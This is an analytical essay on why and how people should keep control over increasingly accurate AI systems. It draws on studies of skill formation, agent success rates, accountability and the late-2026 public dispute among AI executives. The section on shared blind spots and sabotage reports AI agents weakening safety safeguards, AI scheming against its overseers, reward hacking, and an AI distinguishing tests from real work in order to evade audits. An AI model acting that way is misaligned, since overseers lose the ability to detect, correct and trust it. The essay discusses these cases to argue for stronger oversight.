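Interviews and observation show what this can look like at work. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) describes a developer who stopped an AI agent when its reasoning went wrong, but didn't know the finished code well enough to find a small bug in it. Participants who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file. Two who had typed almost none of their code were just as fast, because their team's shared instructions had made the agent use structures they already knew. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 junior developers, most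 of whom said that learning through AI was shallower. Some set themselves rules to prevent this, such as never using a function they didn't understand.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) is the only one of these studies that covers years. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI and instead looked for traces of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed these traces one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain.

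Users who had reached elite contests that ban AI showed no significant slowdown. Among those who had started programming on the site in the AI era, a larger shift towards the "AI pattern" was associated with higher team scores at one of these contests (p = 0.055). Yao thinks such people use AI to support their practice, while many others use it to replace practice. That explanation fits the shorter experiments, but the "AI pattern" could partly reflect programmers choosing easier problems, which they would also solve more often at the first attempt.

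### When people learn from AI

People can also keep some of the benefit of working with AI when they no longer have it. Yao notes that agents at the customer-support firm that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied still worked faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they got it. Minnesota law students who used AI early in a set of tasks did better later without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an interview with one of the researchers.

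The form of help seems to matter. In a high-school mathematics experiment that Yao describes, an ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48% but lowered later exam grades by 17%. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, without the later loss. *AI Cosmos* (2026) reports that immediate learning gains were 0.56 standard deviations larger with a system designed for teaching than with a plain assistant (interval 0.10 to 1.05). Feedback probably matters too, as Berger and colleagues' reanalysis suggested.

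Who benefits may depend on prior expertise. Yao also summarises a trial in which patent lawyers had AI for three months and then did a task without it. Senior lawyers outperformed colleagues who had never had the AI. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly. Practice can also make people less dependent on AI, as the more experienced fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study no longer needed its quotations.

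### Months and years

None of this shows what years of daily use do to a person's skill. The effects of a 15-minute session might build up, or fade as people learn when to ask for a hint and when to ask for an answer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the evidence is missing. Experiments can measure skill, but only in a few people over a short time, while companies' usage records cover millions of people for years but don't show what those people could do alone.

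A longer trial would also have to measure control directly, because how well people solve fractions or find growths without AI is only indirect evidence of it. Researchers could have one group use AI regularly for a year while another works unaided, then give both groups wrong AI answers and compare how many each group catches. The trial would need hard cases as well as easy ones, because someone could lose the ability to spot subtle mistakes but still notice obvious ones.

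## Why keep people in control where AI is more accurate?

People should keep control mainly because an AI's accuracy doesn't determine what a decision should achieve, and because an AI with a good record may still be cheating. Both are reasons for people to control an AI's aims and check its work. They are weaker reasons to give a person a veto over every case, because a veto that makes decisions worse harms the patients or borrowers affected.

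### How much AI now does alone

AI now completes a large share of long tasks without help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the rise may come from researchers changing what they hand over, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

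The kind of task matters more than its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. If agents ran the same risk of failing in every hour of work, doubling the length of a task would square their chance of success, reducing it from 46% to about 21%. The estimate for the longer tasks is 35%, so agents seem to fail at some tasks whatever their length, though researchers may also choose more carefully which long tasks to delegate.

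Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The score is the share of real freelance projects on which judges rate an AI agent's work at least as good as a professional's. When researchers introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. METR (2026) estimated in January that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, tasks would become about 17 times longer in a year.

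At Google DeepMind, AI wrote 91.3% of code changes by September. But only 11.9% of requests to merge new code went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, made corrections or rewrote important parts. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) also reports that about 88% of changes needed a person, and that the lab's AI progress did not speed up significantly.

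The 88% figure measures how often people took part, so it doesn't show how many of those changes would have failed without them. It may also be out of date. By late November, the lab's chief was calling AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

### What is left for people to add

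The complementarity region is the set of cases that the AI gets wrong and the person gets right, so it can't be larger than the AI's share of failures. At OpenAI, it would be at most 21% of monitoring tasks and at most 75% of tasks that involve code for running models. As agents improve, the region shrinks on work they already do well. But people also start giving them longer and harder tasks, where the region may still be large.

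People can use the region only if they notice the AI's failures, and noticing them may take much longer in a proof or a program than in a quiz answer. OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematical results on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026).

AI's results stay uneven partly because some work is easier to check. Huxiu's article argues that a program can judge a game or a proof automatically, but there is no ready test for a new research direction or a trade-off between values. An AI trained to score well on a substitute test may learn to exploit that test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents perform substantially worse when they are scored on the work as a whole and not just on what an algorithm can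 check.

AI also has trouble with requirements that nobody wrote down. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a test from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, has larger tasks and stricter grading than the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon's from 47.5% to 26.3%. Cognition says that models struggle to infer what users want, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term effects of their changes. We can't tell from the scores how much of the fall comes from these weaknesses, because task size and grading changed at the same time.

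People may not keep their advantage in judgement for long. OpenAI researchers said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that an AI agent had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. A case for human control therefore needs reasons that would still hold if people lost that advantage.

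### Who decides what counts as a good outcome?

Jain and colleagues, whose fact-checking system sent doubtful sentences to people, expect oversight to still need people when AI checks facts better than people do. One reason is that people are more accurate by definition in cases that depend on human preferences. The robot that served food without accounting for the marshmallow its user wanted got such a case wrong. Only the user could decide which piece was right, however well the robot used the fork.

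This authority covers only a person's own wishes, so it doesn't make a loan officer an authority on what the baker wants, or a doctor an authority on what matters to her patient. People also misjudge which choices they will be glad they made, and an AI that knows someone's history might predict that better than they can.

Jain and colleagues accept that AI may become good at predicting what people would want in unfamiliar situations, but they doubt that it could do so in completely new ones without consulting anyone, particularly as values change.

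Even a perfect prediction of what people would choose would not replace their choice. An election would still be necessary if a pollster could always predict the winner, because the winner's right to govern comes from the votes. The same reasoning applies to public decisions that AI might make, such as how to divide a health budget.

### Who answers for the decision?

Somebody has to explain a bad decision, put it right and bear the consequences. An AI can produce an explanation, but it can't pay compensation or lose a professional licence. That is a good reason to require a responsible person or organisation, but not necessarily to have a person make each decision. Carmakers, for example, are responsible for faulty brakes in cars that other people drive.

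A bank could likewise take responsibility for its credit score by testing it, publishing its error rates and compensating applicants it wrongly refused. This might protect the baker better than the signature of an officer who had two minutes to read his file. He would still need someone with the power to reopen his case, because he can't tell from an overall error rate whether the score was wrong about him.

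### Shared blind spots and hidden sabotage

An AI can make fewer mistakes than people and still do more damage if everyone uses it. Suppose loan officers at three banks each refuse one deserving applicant in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. About one deserving applicant in 1,000 can't borrow from any of the banks. If the banks switch to one shared credit score that wrongly refuses one in 20, each bank makes half as many mistakes, but 50 in 1,000 can't borrow from any of them.

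Real loan officers share some prejudices, so their mistakes overlap too. If the officers all follow the score, keeping them in charge changes nothing. The banks could also get some variety by using different AI systems, though these may have similar weaknesses. In the photograph experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, networks resembled one another more than they resembled people.

An AI might also deceive its overseers on purpose. Jain and colleagues warn that advanced systems may learn to "scheme", which here includes sabotaging the process that checks them. People can do this too, but institutions have much more experience guarding against dishonest people. The concern has some basis in practice, since EconoTimes describes an OpenAI incident report from October in which two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

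Average accuracy is a poor measure of the risk of sabotage. If an AI sabotaged one job in 1,000, a test of 500 randomly chosen jobs would include no sabotage about 61% of the time. If the AI could tell tests from real work, it could pass any number of tests. This is a strong argument against relying on an AI's record alone, but human control helps only if the overseers can recognise sabotage. In the transcripts that Xu and colleagues used, people caught some manipulation that the AI missed, but the two did about equally well overall.

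### Making cheating harder

Jain and colleagues suggest that a team of people and AI may resist reward hacking better than either alone, though they did not test this. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. An AI trained to satisfy one checker may learn that checker's weaknesses. If it also has to satisfy a checker with different weaknesses, fewer tricks will work.

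Suppose an AI checker misses 10% of attempts to cheat and a person misses 40%. Both check every attempt, and either can block it. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of attempts get through. If every attempt that fools the AI also fools the person, 10% get through, the same as with the AI alone.

Confidence-based routing doesn't provide this double check, because a case never reaches a person if a trick has made the AI checker confidently wrong. The designer could fix this by also sending people a random sample of the confident cases. If people see 5% of those cases and recognise 60% of the cheating they see, each attempt has a 3% chance of discovery. Over 100 independent attempts, they have about a 95% chance of discovering at least one. People can therefore expose repeated cheating while the AI decides almost everything, provided somebody can act on what they find.

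### When someone else pays for the control

The strongest objection to human control is that it can harm the people whose cases are being decided. In the trial with difficult kidney cases, doctors who had seen GPT-5's suggestion still did worse than GPT-5 alone. If the same gap held in a clinic, letting doctors disagree with GPT-5 would mean that about 20 fewer patients in every 100 got a correct diagnosis.

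The objection shows that it matters who has control. A patient's right to refuse an operation protects her own life and values, but a doctor's right to overrule an AI's more accurate diagnosis gives the patient no extra say. The doctor's right therefore has to be justified in another way, such as by fewer deaths or better protection against a faulty system.

Jain and colleagues partly agree with the objection. They see "little rationale" for keeping people in most decisions if AI alone keeps outperforming people and AI working together, though they hope research on complementarity will prevent this. But their conclusion is too broad if it rests on accuracy alone, because accuracy counts every mistake equally.

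Suppose an AI makes 40 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Of these, 38 are ordinary mistakes that do one unit of harm each, and two are disasters that do 100 units each. A reviewer corrects ten mistakes, including both disasters, but turns 20 right answers into ordinary mistakes. Accuracy falls from 96% to 95%, but total harm falls from 238 units to 50. If the reviewer had added the same 20 mistakes but corrected ten ordinary ones and missed both disasters, harm would have risen to 248 units. The case for review therefore depends on evidence that people catch the worst errors.

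Nominal human control can also do harm by hiding who decides, as Green warned about oversight laws. If a bank says its officers make the decisions, a refused applicant will complain about the officer, even though the people who chose the score's data and cut-off may have settled the result months earlier.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears a similar loss across whole societies. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports for *Newsweek* that Harari worries people will no longer understand finance, politics or science within five to 20 years. People could then still have the formal right to overrule AI but not know when to use it.

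### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies argued publicly about some of these questions in late November. Mills (2026), citing people familiar with internal discussions, reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. Supporters of this view point to self-driving cars. They say people should drive far less, if at all, once the evidence shows that these cars are safer than human drivers.

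Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, opposed a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said people should keep agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Axios that expecting a handover is very common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who expects one welcomes it.

Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024, he suggested that AI systems might lead research and give people instructions. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

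Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that Amodei thinks AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that efficiency does not justify giving up self-determination. He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks more automation of tasks is clearly desirable in many cases and would save lives (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*), but that some uses may need to slow or stop.

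Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) points out that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

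Altman and Amodei each called handing society's government or future to AI a "terrible idea". EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) finds that they and Wang agree people should keep authority, but differ on whether people might surrender it or become unable to exercise it. All three lead businesses that build and sell automation, so what their products let users refuse or change is better evidence than their statements.

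### Doing the task and setting the aim

Amodei's distinction is useful because an AI can be more accurate than a person only once someone has decided what it should achieve. Suppose a bank gains G when a borrower repays and loses L when one doesn't. If p is the chance that the borrower won't repay, the bank should lend when

p < G / (G + L)

If G is 1 and L is 4, the bank should lend when the risk is below 20%. If the bank decides that a repaid loan is worth twice as much because it helps keep a local shop open, the limit rises to 33%. An AI may estimate p better than any loan officer, but how much a local shop is worth can't be worked out from p. The bank, its regulators and the public can argue about that value and leave the estimate to the AI.

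Setting the aim is harder to separate from carrying it out in long tasks. An agent that spends eight hours on a program makes many choices its user never mentioned, such as whether speed matters more than ease of repair. Cognition's finding about unstated constraints suggests that agents often choose badly. So a person who sets the aim at the start also needs a chance to see these choices and change them.

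Some of Amodei's earlier remarks concern aims as well as tasks. Someone who leads a research group decides which questions are worth asking. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. He said the distribution could derive from human values, but an AI that judged what deserves a reward would be doing more than completing a task.

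The distinction is weakest where AI helps build its successors. Writing training code is a task, but that code can affect the next system's goals and how easily people can check that system. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. Here, leading means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

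Amodei wants meaningful human supervision when AI builds its successors, because AI that does this too independently could advance faster than people can control it or adapt to it. The Rundown AI describes an example in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to put the repair into use. The engineer had the final decision, but she controlled the result only if she understood the repair well enough to judge whether to refuse it.
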